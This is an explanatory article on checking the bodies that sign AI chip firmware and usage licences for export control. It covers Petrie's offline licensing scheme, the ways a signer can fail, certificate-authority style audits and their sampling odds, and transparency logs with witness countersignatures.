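# Audits, public logs and outside monitoring as checks on those who sign AI chip firmware

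## What an AI chip signing authority signs, and how it can fail

An AI chip signing authority is a body that uses cryptographic keys to approve the firmware or licences that an AI chip accepts. AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip, which checks it at startup. Nvidia and other chip makers sign their own firmware, so they are already signing authorities in that sense. A licence is a signed digital file that lets one particular chip do a stated amount of work, after which the chip stops until it receives another. These licences are unrelated to the export permits that governments also call licences. No authority appears to be signing them for AI chips at present.

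Interest in the idea comes from export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and smugglers have found ways around the rules. A chip that needs a new licence every few weeks would be of little use to a smuggler once its current licence expired. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (James Petrie, 2024) describes a version that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update, including to some chips they had already sold.

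Such a scheme replaces one problem of trust with another, because whoever holds the keys could unlock, alter or shut down every chip that accepts them. A chip cannot distinguish a proper signature from an improper one made with the same key, so outsiders would need a way to check that the signer uses the keys properly. They could use periodic audits, a public log of every signature, independent monitoring, or some combination. Few people have discussed this question for AI chips in particular, and most of the evidence comes from organisations that sign website certificates and from makers of ordinary firmware.

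### Signatures, secure boot and rollback protection

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file *m*, the signer computes a hash *H(m)*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can check whether the signature is valid. Without the private key, no feasible amount of computing will produce a valid signature.

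A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key on exactly these bytes, but not who used it, when, or whether the rules allowed it. Most of the difficulty in overseeing a signer comes from not knowing those three things.

Careful signers keep the private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without releasing the key. Staff send the module a hash and get a signature back, and the owner can require two or more people to approve each request. An HSM makes the key hard to copy, but a person with the right credentials, or an intruder who controls the computer connected to the module, can still request a signature on the wrong file. The module typically receives only the file's hash, which does not show whether the file is a tested release or a sabotaged one.

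Secure boot makes a chip check the signature on its firmware before running it. At the factory, the maker stores its public key, or a hash of that key, in memory that nobody can later rewrite, along with a small program. This program runs first when the power comes on. It reads the firmware from storage, computes its hash, checks the signature using the maker's key and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. Modified firmware fails the check, and the chip does not start. In Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, a separate security component performs the check before the processor can boot, according to the product brief that Petrie quotes.

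The signature on a firmware file does not normally expire. Suppose version 6 of the firmware has a bug that lets an owner escape some restriction, and the maker fixes it in version 7. Version 6 still has a genuine signature, so an owner who prefers the bug can reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that records the lowest version the chip will accept and can only go up. Designers often build the counter from eFuses, microscopic links that the chip can burn but not restore. Once the counter reaches 7, version 6 no longer starts. But a chip whose counter is still at 5 will accept version 6 indefinitely, so Petrie wants owners to raise the counter and then prove that they have done so.

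A chip uses attestation to prove what firmware it is running. It compiles a report on itself, including the firmware version, and signs it with a private key unique to that device. The chip maker keeps the list of matching public keys, so anyone checking the report has to trust the maker about which keys belong to real chips.

### Petrie's design for licences

Two reports from January 2024, one by Onni Aarne and colleagues and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, had described "offline licensing", in which a chip can check a licence without contacting anyone. Petrie specified the simplest version he could. His licence is a small file with a signature and three fields: the device ID of the chip that may use it, a licence ID number that rises with every licence issued, and an allowance in clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor's work).

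The paper's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, an ordinary rate for such chips, this is six to eight days of running time. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time closely. Chips also tend to have several clocks, and a mismatch between their counts could expose tampering.

Once secure boot has finished, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory. It accepts one only if:

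- the device ID in the licence matches the chip's own;
- the licence ID is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before;
- the allowance is reasonable, which rules out a negative number, for instance;
- the signature verifies against the regulator's public key.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's ID as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for the next licence. If no licence passes, the chip requests one and performs no computations until it receives a valid one.

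Each check prevents a particular kind of licence misuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three: counterfeiting a licence, using one twice on the same chip, and sharing one among many chips. It also cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they already have.

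The defence against reuse is the difficult one because it needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests spare eFuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each week-long licence burned one fuse, a hundred fuses would last less than two years. He would compensate by making the licences larger, but then each wrongly signed licence would be more useful to whoever obtained it. For chips with no suitable memory, he proposes that the chip generate a request containing fresh random data each time it starts, and that the regulator sign an answer valid only for that request. The regulator's key would then be in constant use, which would make it harder to guard than a key that staff bring out on a schedule.

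Petrie leaves open who the regulator should be, but prefers that it not be the chip maker, which might grant a doubtful licence to avoid bad publicity from refusing it. The maker could still distribute licences from its existing servers. Formally, then, one body would decide who may run a chip and another would write its firmware.

Whoever holds the firmware key can override that division. A chip can identify the regulator only by its public key, which in Petrie's design is stored in the firmware that the maker signs. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore replace the regulator's key, remove the licence check or stop the meter. Someone with the licence key can do much less, since a forged licence only adds running time to a chip that still enforces the rules. Oversight confined to the regulator would therefore miss the more powerful key.

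O'Gara and colleagues describe a variant in which the chip keeps the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify. This prevents anyone from swapping the key, but new firmware could still skip the licence check if firmware performs it. The check would stop depending on the firmware signing key only if circuitry enforced licences by itself. Drawing on Aarne's report, Petrie estimated in 2024 that a more robust hardware design could reach new chips in two to four years, compared with about a year for the firmware version.

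### Where things stand in December 2026

Firmware signing is routine, but licence signing is still a proposal with some prototypes. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a paper on controlling AI agents through computing budgets, places offline licensing among the mechanisms at that stage.

The Chip Security Act, the measure closest to becoming law in the United States, concerns where chips are and does not address what they may run. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 4 December the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, with minimal changes. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress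 had not yet passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a late-June version of the Act offered for the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether chips have been illegally diverted. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The amendment's examples include periodic on-site audits or inventories, location checks by network signal, and periodic attestations by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. (An attestation here is a company's statement, not the signed report that a chip produces about itself.) The duties do not apply to chips inside the United States. An earlier draft, the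 U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), identifies the covered chips by export-control categories such as 3A090 and allows the Secretary to narrow these to products marketed for AI data centres.

The June 2026 text does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it does not ban one either. The drafting has still moved away from disabling chips. The marked-up draft of July 2025 listed methods to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips among the subjects for government study, and the June 2026 text does not include them.

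Reporting duties have also loosened. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's version, under which the final rule "includes a reporting requirement" for chips that a mechanism cannot verify. Under the June text, the rule "may include" one. In both versions the duty concerns diverted chips and tampering, so a chip maker that lost its signing key would not have to report the loss under it unless the loss showed up as diversion or tampering. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the export-control bureau would need ten more employees under the Act. Their tasks would include processing export applications, but none would issue licences for a chip to read.

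Nvidia has started on location checks without waiting for the law. In March its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, has since said Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud firms specialising in AI must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

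Location checks and licensing can both involve a chip, a distant server and a signature, but the chip signs in a location check, whereas in licensing it verifies an outsider's signature. In the ping method that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with its own private key. An outsider verifies the signature, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Several servers together can narrow down the chip's position. A failed location check gives an official something to investigate, while a failed licence check stops the chip. The firmware key matters to both, because a maker that can change the firmware may also be able to change how a chip answers a ping.

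The Chip Security Act would cover only tracking, but Foster wants to go further. He had earlier told Reuters that he planned a bill both to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from booting. Infobae, citing his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that he will propose a stricter law in 2027, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Somebody would have to hold the key that signs those licences, and Infobae does not say who.

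### Six ways a signer can fail

Research on chip licensing has mostly focused on dishonest chip owners. In Petrie's catalogue of attacks, owners reload old firmware, reuse licences, stockpile licences in case they are later cut off, and tamper with meters. The signer appears mainly as a victim of theft or of a disloyal employee. Judging whether the signer itself deserves trust requires a longer list. Six failures matter, and they leave evidence in different places.

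*Weak key custody* means that the signing authority protects its private key poorly, though no harm has come of it yet. For example, the key may sit on an ordinary server instead of in an HSM, one employee may be able to sign alone, or a backup copy may lie in an unlocked cabinet. Because no improper signature exists, nothing on the chips or in any record of signatures would reveal the danger. Someone would have to examine the equipment and procedures to find it.

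With a *stolen key used elsewhere*, the thief signs on his own machine, and every signature verifies. Makers of ordinary computer firmware have lost keys in this way. A thief with the licence key could license any chip whose ID he knew, and with the firmware key he could do without licences. The forged signatures would not appear in the signer's records, because the signer did not make them. The evidence would be in the forged files and on the chips that ran them. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would make a single theft useless but would not protect the firmware key. Repair is slow in any case, because the maker has to release firmware with a new public key for the regulator and get the rollback counter raised on every chip, and the owners who profit from forged licences have the least reason to cooperate.

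An *unauthorised signature made inside* comes from the signer's own equipment, by mistake or on purpose. A clerk who typed 10<sup>18</sup> cycles instead of 10<sup>15</sup> would license a chip for sixteen years or more, and the chip would accept the file unless its firmware capped allowances. An engineer might sign a test version of the firmware with the licence check switched off. This category also includes signatures obtained by an intruder who cannot copy a key out of an HSM but can send requests to it. The signer's records may well contain an entry for an unauthorised signature made inside, unless the culprit can also edit the records.

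*Approved firmware with a flaw or a hidden function* has passed review and been signed by the right people, but it contains a bug, or a back door that someone planted before the review. Petrie mentions an employee of a chip maker who introduces a back door or creates a modified version of the firmware. This counts as an unauthorised signature if the employee secretly signs the altered version, but as approved firmware with a hidden function if the code goes through normal approval. The distinction matters because checking a valid signature won't reveal a fault in the code, so someone has to examine the code itself. Petrie asks for thorough testing of each version, review by auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to test it) with no ties to chip makers, and rewards for researchers who report bugs.

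*Secret signing for a chosen target* happens when a government orders the signer to secretly approve firmware or a licence made for the chips of one company or one foreign state. The firmware might copy out data or shut the chips down on command. O'Gara and colleagues warn in general terms that governments could use controls built into chips for surveillance. Internal controls designed to catch a rogue employee offer no protection, because management knows about the signature and consents to it, perhaps because the law leaves no choice. A licence would hide such an order better than ordinary firmware would. Ordinary firmware is the same for every chip of a given model, so a version sent to a single customer looks odd to anyone able to compare it with the others. Every licence names a single chip by design, so one signed for a hidden purpose can look like all the rest.

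*Concealment* can follow any of the other failures. The signer learns that its key has leaked, or that it has signed something it should not have, and keeps quiet while chip owners and governments continue to rely on its signatures. A company might do this because replacing a key across hundreds of thousands of chips is expensive and interrupts customers' work, and Petrie expects chip makers to put low cost and minimal disruption ahead of other aims. A government signer might keep quiet because an admission would alert smugglers that the chips' restrictions could be bypassed. Unless the original fault left a trace elsewhere, the only proof of what the signer knew, and when, is in its own incident reports and its staff's memories.

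## The case for periodic audits

Weak key custody leaves no trace on any chip, and concealment may leave none either, so somebody has to look for them inside the signing authority. Website security already relies on such inspections. A certificate authority (CA) signs certificates that bind a website's name to its public key. Browser and operating-system makers decide which CAs their products trust through root programmes, and the main programmes require an outside auditor to examine every year of a CA's work. Microsoft began asking for audits in 2001. Ryan Sleevi, in *What's Wrong with the Ecosystem*, a slide deck from his time at Google, sums up the earlier approach as "Convince us and pay us". Netscape, then a leading browser maker, charged $150,000.

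### How a WebTrust audit works

Many certificate authorities use WebTrust, an audit scheme run by accountants' bodies in the United States and Canada. European auditors mostly use standards from ETSI, a telecommunications standards body.

A WebTrust audit starts from published criteria. CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) includes criteria for moving a key between sites and for destroying every copy of it. The certification authority's managers sign an assertion that their controls met the criteria throughout a stated period. The auditor then tests the controls and gives an opinion.

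In CA/Browser Forum's *Sample detailed report*, a template for an invented company, the auditor's opinion covers whether the managers described their system accurately, whether the controls were suitably designed, and whether they worked throughout the period. An auditor who finds a serious exception can qualify the opinion, which means it holds except for the failing the auditor names. CCADB (2026), a policy that several root programmes share, does not treat a qualification alone as a reason to drop a CA. Otherwise CAs would have even more reason to seek a clean report by any means.

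A point-in-time report covers only whether the controls existed and were well designed on one date, while a period report also covers whether people used them. A new chip signer would have no past to test, so outsiders would have only a point-in-time report for its first year or so.

An auditor or a camera needs to witness the key's creation, because if someone copies the key that day, even flawless controls afterwards will not help. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers agree on common rules, covers this in the *CA Key Pair Generation* section of its Baseline Requirements. When a CA creates a root key, the key at the top of its chain of trust, an auditor must watch or the CA must film the whole process. The auditor then reports on whether staff followed their script.

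### What an auditor would inspect at a chip signer

Somebody would have to rewrite the criteria for chips, but most of the key controls in the sample report would carry over. The auditor would watch staff follow a script to generate the firmware or licence key in a secure room. The script would list each step, each person's role and the serial numbers of the equipment. Everyone present would sign it and note any departure from it.

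For two-person control, the template calls for several people to activate a CA's key together and suggests at least three for a root key. An auditor at a chip signer could ask one employee to try signing alone and check whether the HSM rejects the attempt.

The HSM's records show how staff have used the key since. Under the template, a CA logs every use of a key and each time staff install, activate or retire a cryptographic device. Automatic entries carry a date, the identity of whoever made them and a sequence number, so a missing number would prompt questions.

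Auditors can use approval files to check whether a signature followed the rules, which they can't tell from the signature alone. For a licence, the file might hold the application, the chip's device ID, evidence of who owns the chip and the names of the staff who approved it. For firmware, the auditor could compute the hash of the release that passed testing and compare it with the hash that staff sent to the HSM. If the hashes differ, somebody signed a different file from the one that passed testing.

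The auditor would also open the safe where the backups are. The template requires backup copies of a key to be protected at least as well as the key in use, and staff must follow a script when they destroy old copies. The auditor would check personnel files to see whether the signer vetted people before giving them access, and compare the files with the HSM's list of users to see whether anyone who has left can still sign.

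### What only an auditor can see

An audit can find a weakness, such as a backup key in an unlocked cabinet, before anyone exploits it. Incident reports from certificate authorities (CAs) include faults of this kind. In 2025 an auditor found that GTLSCA, a CA, had not properly checked the work of the outside firm that ran its vulnerability scans, and that the scans had missed some website hosts. Audits can also cover "parked" keys, which a CA has generated but not used, and which outsiders cannot detect because the keys have signed nothing. Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* records a March 2025 rule that requires CAs to identify these keys in their auditors' annual reports.

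Mozilla (2026) tallied certificate authority (CA) incidents by type and listed 19 audit findings, 14 disclosure failures and 5 mis-issuances, in which a CA signed a basic website certificate that the rules did not allow. The tally does not separate dangerous findings from clerical ones, so it is better evidence that auditors find problems than that they prevent harm.

Auditors can also read information that must stay secret. An auditor judging a licence may need to know which company bought the chip and what it plans to do with it. An auditor judging a firmware release may need details of a flaw that the maker has not yet fixed on customers' chips. Publishing either could hurt customers or help attackers, but an auditor with a duty of confidence can read both and publish only a conclusion.

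Under this arrangement, however, readers of the auditor's conclusion learn little about how the auditor reached it. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary audit reports give only limited visibility into the controls and tests behind them. Mozilla will therefore require CAs that serve websites to obtain a Detailed Controls Report for audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027. The report must describe each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. According to Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Frequently Asked Questions*, the reports will stay confidential between the CA, the auditor and Mozilla, which will ask for one when it has a reason to. They can include weaknesses too small for the auditor to qualify its opinion. In a similar arrangement for chips, a government could take Mozilla's place and read the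 confidential reports.

Some failures would get past even a good audit of this type. The auditor might find the weakness that let a thief copy the key, but not the files the thief forged with it elsewhere. Testing controls will not reveal a back door in approved firmware. If a government orders a secret signature, the managers who sign the assertion may be the ones hiding it from the auditor.

### What a sample can catch, and how late

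A busy signer would produce more approval files than an auditor could read, so the auditor would take a sample. Suppose the authority signs 100,000 licences and the auditor examines a random 3,000 of them (3%). Each bad licence has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad licences is about 1 − 0.97<sup>*k*</sup>. The table compares this with an auditor who reads only 100 files.

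| Bad licences among 100,000 | Chance of catching at least one, 3,000 files read | Chance of catching at least one, 100 files read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 52 | 79% | 5% |
| 100 | 95% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the auditor recognises a bad licence on reading its file. The 3% comes from the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which require each CA to check itself every quarter by reviewing a random sample of at least 3% of its new certificates. Outside auditors choose their own samples, and their reports may not give the sample sizes. Slides from a March 2026 CA/Browser Forum meeting list a goal of requiring audit statements to disclose sampling methods, for periods beginning on or after 15 January 2027.

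The odds of detection also depend on how the cheating works. With week-long licences of the kind Petrie describes, keeping one smuggled chip running for a year takes 52 bad licences, and a 3% sample would probably catch at least one. A corrupt employee would do better to sign a single licence with an enormous allowance. The sample would probably miss it, but a computer could search all 100,000 records for unusual allowances in seconds. Auditors need to sample only the files that a person has to read. They could probably examine every firmware signature, since a chip maker would release far fewer firmware versions than a regulator would sign licences.

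Even a successful audit reveals a bad signature late. The Baseline Requirements allow an audit period of up to a year, and the CA must publish the report within three months of the period's end (92 days under the CCADB policy). If the period is a full year and the CA publishes on the last permitted day, a bad signature from the end of the period comes to light after 3 months and one from the beginning after 15. The average delay is nine months if bad signatures are spread evenly over the year. Root programmes enforce the deadline. D-Trust, a CA, filed a public incident report about uploading its audit letters 12 days late in January 2026.

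A week-long licence would have expired long before the auditor reported it, so the audit could not have stopped the chip from doing the work. It could still lead the signer to dismiss the culprit or repair the control that failed. The delay can also exceed 15 months, since auditors can overlook a fault for years. iTrusChina, another CA, learned from its auditor in January 2026 that its records of website checks had lacked a required version number since July 2018.

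### Who pays the auditor

Certificate authorities (CAs) choose and pay their own auditors. *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, calls this a moral hazard. An auditor who presses a client to replace vague language in its policies may lose the client, while a missed problem harms web users, who had no say in the audit. The post also questions whether accountants are suited to the job. They confirm that staff follow the documented procedure, whereas a security tester would check whether the procedure is safe, so a clean report means that the CA met the minimum. The post gives no figures for how often auditors go easy on clients, and it promotes AI tools as the remedy, but the incentive it describes would apply equally to a chip maker that hired its own auditor.

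Root programmes have some ways to respond to poor audits. Mozilla opens a public case when it learns that an auditor missed or failed to report a CA's problem, and anyone else may open one too. Mozilla's *Auditor Compliance* explains that nobody publicly audits the auditors in a way that would make their performance easy to judge, so Mozilla looks for patterns across cases. It cannot make an auditor answer, and a case may close without a reply. It can refuse an auditor's work, and it no longer accepts audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, as part of the remedies for failures at the CA WoSign. Under the CCADB policy, a root programme that finds an audit inadequate may make the CA pay for another, from a new auditor if necessary.

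A chip regulator could go further and appoint the auditor itself, paying from a levy on signers. The auditor's next contract would then depend on satisfying the regulator. But Petrie would rather have a regulator than a chip maker sign licences. A regulator that signed them would be appointing its own auditor, so some other body, such as a legislature's audit office, would have to choose. The CA/Browser Forum's rules for the web are lenient on this point. They let a government CA use an internal audit scheme if the CA's own policy requires one, provided that the scheme covers the same requirements or has comparable criteria open to public review.

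More thorough audits would also cost more. Ben Wilson proposed the Detailed Controls Report for Mozilla in *MRSP 3.1* (2026). Another participant, Aaron Gable, feared that it would substantially raise CAs' audit costs, although he expected the whole industry to benefit from more detail. The expense should matter less for AI chips, because a few signing authorities would control very valuable equipment.

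### Visits that the signer can prepare for

A signer that knows when an audit is coming can hide or correct poor practices just before it. Rehman raises this objection to the "periodic" on-site audits in the Chip Security Act, which concern the companies that hold exported chips. She argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because otherwise the companies could move incriminating objects off-site first. She notes that nuclear inspectors make such visits alongside scheduled ones.

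Staff can prepare for an audit, but this is less of a problem with a signer than with a chip holder, because an audit of a signer covers a whole year of records. To hide a year in which one person signed alone, staff would have to forge months of HSM logs, door records and approval files that all agree with one another. They can most easily hide lapses that leave no record, such as an unlocked cabinet, a password on a sticky note or an HSM left ready to sign over lunch.

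Unannounced visits would help most with those habits, because an inspector with the right to arrive on any working day would see the signing room as it usually is. The Baseline Requirements' chapter on audits does not require such visits, so the case for them here rests on reasoning rather than on results from CAs. The visits could be short, since the annual audit would still cover the records. The signer would need to let the inspector in promptly, and the inspector would need security clearance in advance if the authority held government secrets.

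### Problems that disappear before the report

A signer can also correct a violation before it reaches the audit report. In January 2016, Peter Bowen of Amazon asked on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list whether auditors were finding violations and not reporting them. Sleevi (2016), in *Misissuance of certificates*, answered "Yes" and said he had heard of preliminary audits that found violations, sometimes involving large numbers of certificates. The certificate authority (CA) would revoke the certificates and update the documents describing its controls, and the auditor would then approve them. In other cases, someone privately told a CA about a fault, the CA revoked the certificates, and the audit sample happened to miss them. As far as Sleevi knew, the CA had no duty to tell the auditor, and he called the result "ghost misissuance".

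Sleevi did not name his sources or the CAs, so his account shows how quiet fixing works but not how common it was. Current rules address much of what he described. Under the CCADB policy, an audit statement must list every finding by the auditor and every incident that the CA disclosed or a third party reported during the audit period. It must not present a violation as a "recommendation" or an "opportunity for improvement". CAs must also publish audit findings within 72 hours, but they sometimes miss that deadline. GTLSCA, for example, received its audit report on 13 December 2025 and realised on 6 January that it had not disclosed a finding. In *ANF AC*, a 2026 incident report for the CA of that name, the user pablo blames a similar delay on misjudging whether the findings needed reporting.

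Mandatory disclosure still depends on someone admitting the problem or finding it independently. In one case on Bugzilla, the public tracker where CAs file incident reports, a CA said it had identified a fault in April 2025, although the fault had ended in November 2023. A reviewer asked whether the CA had known in 2023 and, if so, why it had not filed a report then. A disclosure rule with penalties gives employees a reason to speak up and makes silence riskier for managers, but auditors still have to work out where to look.

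Sleevi suggested that auditors look more closely at revocations, since a revoked certificate may point to an undisclosed mistake. A licence signer might leave no such clue, because it could let a bad week-long licence expire instead of revoking it, and never issue another. An auditor would do better to look for chips that received only one licence, replacement licences with smaller allowances, and firmware versions that the maker withdrew soon after release.

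### Records that the signer keeps itself

Each of these searches uses the signer's own records. If an employee signs a licence and deletes its entry, no random sample of those records will include it, however large the sample, so the chance of catching the licence by sampling falls from 3% to zero.

Records can have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. *Certainly*, another incident report from 2026, by the user djeffery, describes how a CA called Certainly found 5,868 certificates missing some or all of their expected log entries. The company had been testing how fast it could issue certificates, and its logging system could not keep up with 280 to 360 a second. Staff discovered the gap, which nobody outside the company could have seen, while working on the annual WebTrust audit. But an auditor who sampled only from the log could not have picked a certificate that had no entry in it.

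An auditor can compare the log with another record, such as the HSM's own count of signatures. This works against a clerk who can edit only one of them. If the signer's managers want to hide a signature, they may control both, so the auditor would need a record that they cannot change.

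## The case for a public log of every signature

A transparency log would give auditors a record that the signer's managers cannot change. Anyone can read it, and its operator can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without detection. A dishonest signer could still leave a signature out, so chips would have to reject firmware or a licence, even with a valid signature, unless it came with proof that the log contained that signature. Anyone who misused the key would then have to record the signature publicly before any chip would accept it.

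Website certificates are logged in a similar way, through a system called Certificate Transparency (CT). *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the logs. The aim is for browsers eventually to refuse any unlogged certificate, which would in effect force certificate authorities to log everything they issue. An earlier IETF draft of the same title (2021) notes that the same mechanism could record any kind of binary data. Several organisations have since applied it to software and firmware, and applying it to chip licences would be a further step.

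### How a log proves what it contains

The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. In a log with eight entries, the operator computes the hash of each, *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>8</sub>, then hashes these in neighbouring pairs, so that *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> together give *h*<sub>12</sub>. That leaves four hashes. Pairing again leaves two, *h*<sub>1234</sub> and *h*<sub>5678</sub>, and hashing those together gives the root hash. Changing a single bit of any entry changes the root hash.

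The operator then signs the root hash together with the number of entries. This signed log state, also called a checkpoint, is only a few lines long, but it commits the operator to the content and order of the whole log.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the proof consists of *h*<sub>4</sub>, *h*<sub>12</sub> and *h*<sub>5678</sub>. A reader who has the entry computes *h*<sub>3</sub>, hashes it with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *h*<sub>34</sub>, hashes that with *h*<sub>12</sub> to get *h*<sub>1234</sub>, and hashes that with *h*<sub>5678</sub> to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log, since nobody can feasibly find false hashes that lead to the same result.

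Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. In a log of about a million entries (2<sup>20</sup>), a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. If a million chips each received a licence every week, the log would gain 52 million entries in a year, and a proof would still need only 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. Older designs chained entries one after another, which made proofs much larger. Crosby and Wallach, who described an early tree-based log, estimated that a simple chain might need an 800 MB trace to do the same job.

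A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose a reader saved the signed state when the log had six entries, with a root that combined *h*<sub>1234</sub> and *h*<sub>56</sub>. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies *h*<sub>1234</sub>, *h*<sub>56</sub> and *h*<sub>78</sub>. The reader recomputes the old root from *h*<sub>1234</sub> and *h*<sub>56</sub>, then adds *h*<sub>78</sub> to recompute the new one. If the operator had altered entry 2 since then, no value of *h*<sub>1234</sub> would produce both roots.

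### Witnesses and the split view

An operator can still cheat by keeping two trees that agree up to some point, after which one contains a forged signature and the other does not. In this attack, called a split view, the operator shows the tree with the forgery to the targeted chip and the clean tree to everyone else. Each tree passes every inclusion and consistency check, so only somebody who compared the two would notice. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) argues that nobody has to trust a log's maintainer because anyone can verify the data the log puts out, but this applies only among people who are looking at the same tree.

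A witness is an independent party that remembers the last log state it approved. When the log's operator presents a new state, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the new state extends the old one. An honest witness therefore never countersigns both branches of a split log. According to *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post on transparency.dev, a website about transparency logs, one witness is enough to confirm that a log is append-only, but it takes several to establish that everyone sees the same version.

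Suppose chips and the people monitoring the log trust the same *n* witnesses, and accept a log state only if at least *q* of them have countersigned it. To present a split view, the operator needs *q* countersignatures on each of two versions, or 2*q* in total. Since there are only *n* witnesses, at least 2*q* − *n* of them must countersign both versions, which no honest witness does. If *q* = 6 and *n* = 9, the operator would have to corrupt at least three witnesses.

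| Countersignatures required from 9 witnesses | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |

A requirement of less than a majority gives no protection, because the operator can send one version to four witnesses and the other to four different ones. A high requirement protects better against collusion but lets a few absent witnesses hold up every release. The formula also assumes that the witnesses are independent. If one company runs four of the nine, a single court order or software flaw could compromise all four. A witness counts as dishonest if a thief has its key or it has lost its record of earlier states.

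Witnesses rule out two contradictory histories, but an operator could still withhold the latest log state from monitors while sending it to a chip. Dated countersignatures limit how long this can go on unnoticed, because a monitor can treat a log state as suspect once its countersignatures are more than, say, a day old.

### One firmware release, from build to chip

A chip maker could log a firmware release by following the steps in Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design*, which uses a pretend toaster as its example. The maker compiles version 8 of its firmware, computes the hash, and puts the hash in a short manifest with details such as the version number and chip model. Staff have the HSM sign the manifest, and the maker submits the signed manifest to the log. The firmware image can stay on an ordinary server. Google's design guide *Transparent Logging* suggests keeping very large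 files elsewhere and logging only their hashes.

The log's operator adds the entry and signs a new log state, and the witnesses countersign it. The maker then packs the inclusion proof and the countersigned state into the update with the firmware and its manifest. *Contour* (2017), an earlier design for software updates, also delivered the proof with the update. It recorded its hash trees on a blockchain instead of using witnesses, so the publisher had to wait for the next block before sending out the update.

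A data centre downloads the update. Before the chip runs it, the checking software confirms that:

- the hash of the firmware matches the one in the manifest;
- the maker's key signed the manifest;
- the inclusion proof leads from the manifest to the root hash;
- the log operator signed that root hash;
- enough trusted witnesses countersigned it.

None of these checks requires a network connection. *STH Witness* explains that the installing tool in Google's demo can also contact a witness directly and compare log states, but countersignatures packed into the update would suit chips kept offline for security. With a common signature scheme, six countersignatures of 64 bytes each and a 640-byte inclusion proof total about a kilobyte. Signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger. The smallest in ML-DSA, one standard for them, is 2,420 bytes, so six would take about 14.5 kilobytes.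 That is trivial for a firmware update but could matter in a chip's small boot memory.

The maker also runs a monitor, a program that reads every new log entry and raises an alarm if the maker's key has signed something the maker does not recognise. The chip would still need its rollback counter, because an old version with a known bug would pass every check on the list.

### Where to check the proof

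The easiest place to check that firmware has been logged is the tool that installs it. The maker could add the check to its own installer without changing the chip, and a cloud company that used the installer would be safe from unlogged firmware. But an owner who wanted to run forged firmware could use a different tool. Google's threat model for the demo includes an attacker who runs arbitrary code on the computer that performs the update. In export control, the chip's owner may be that attacker, so this check protects honest owners from a bad signer but would not stop a smuggler.

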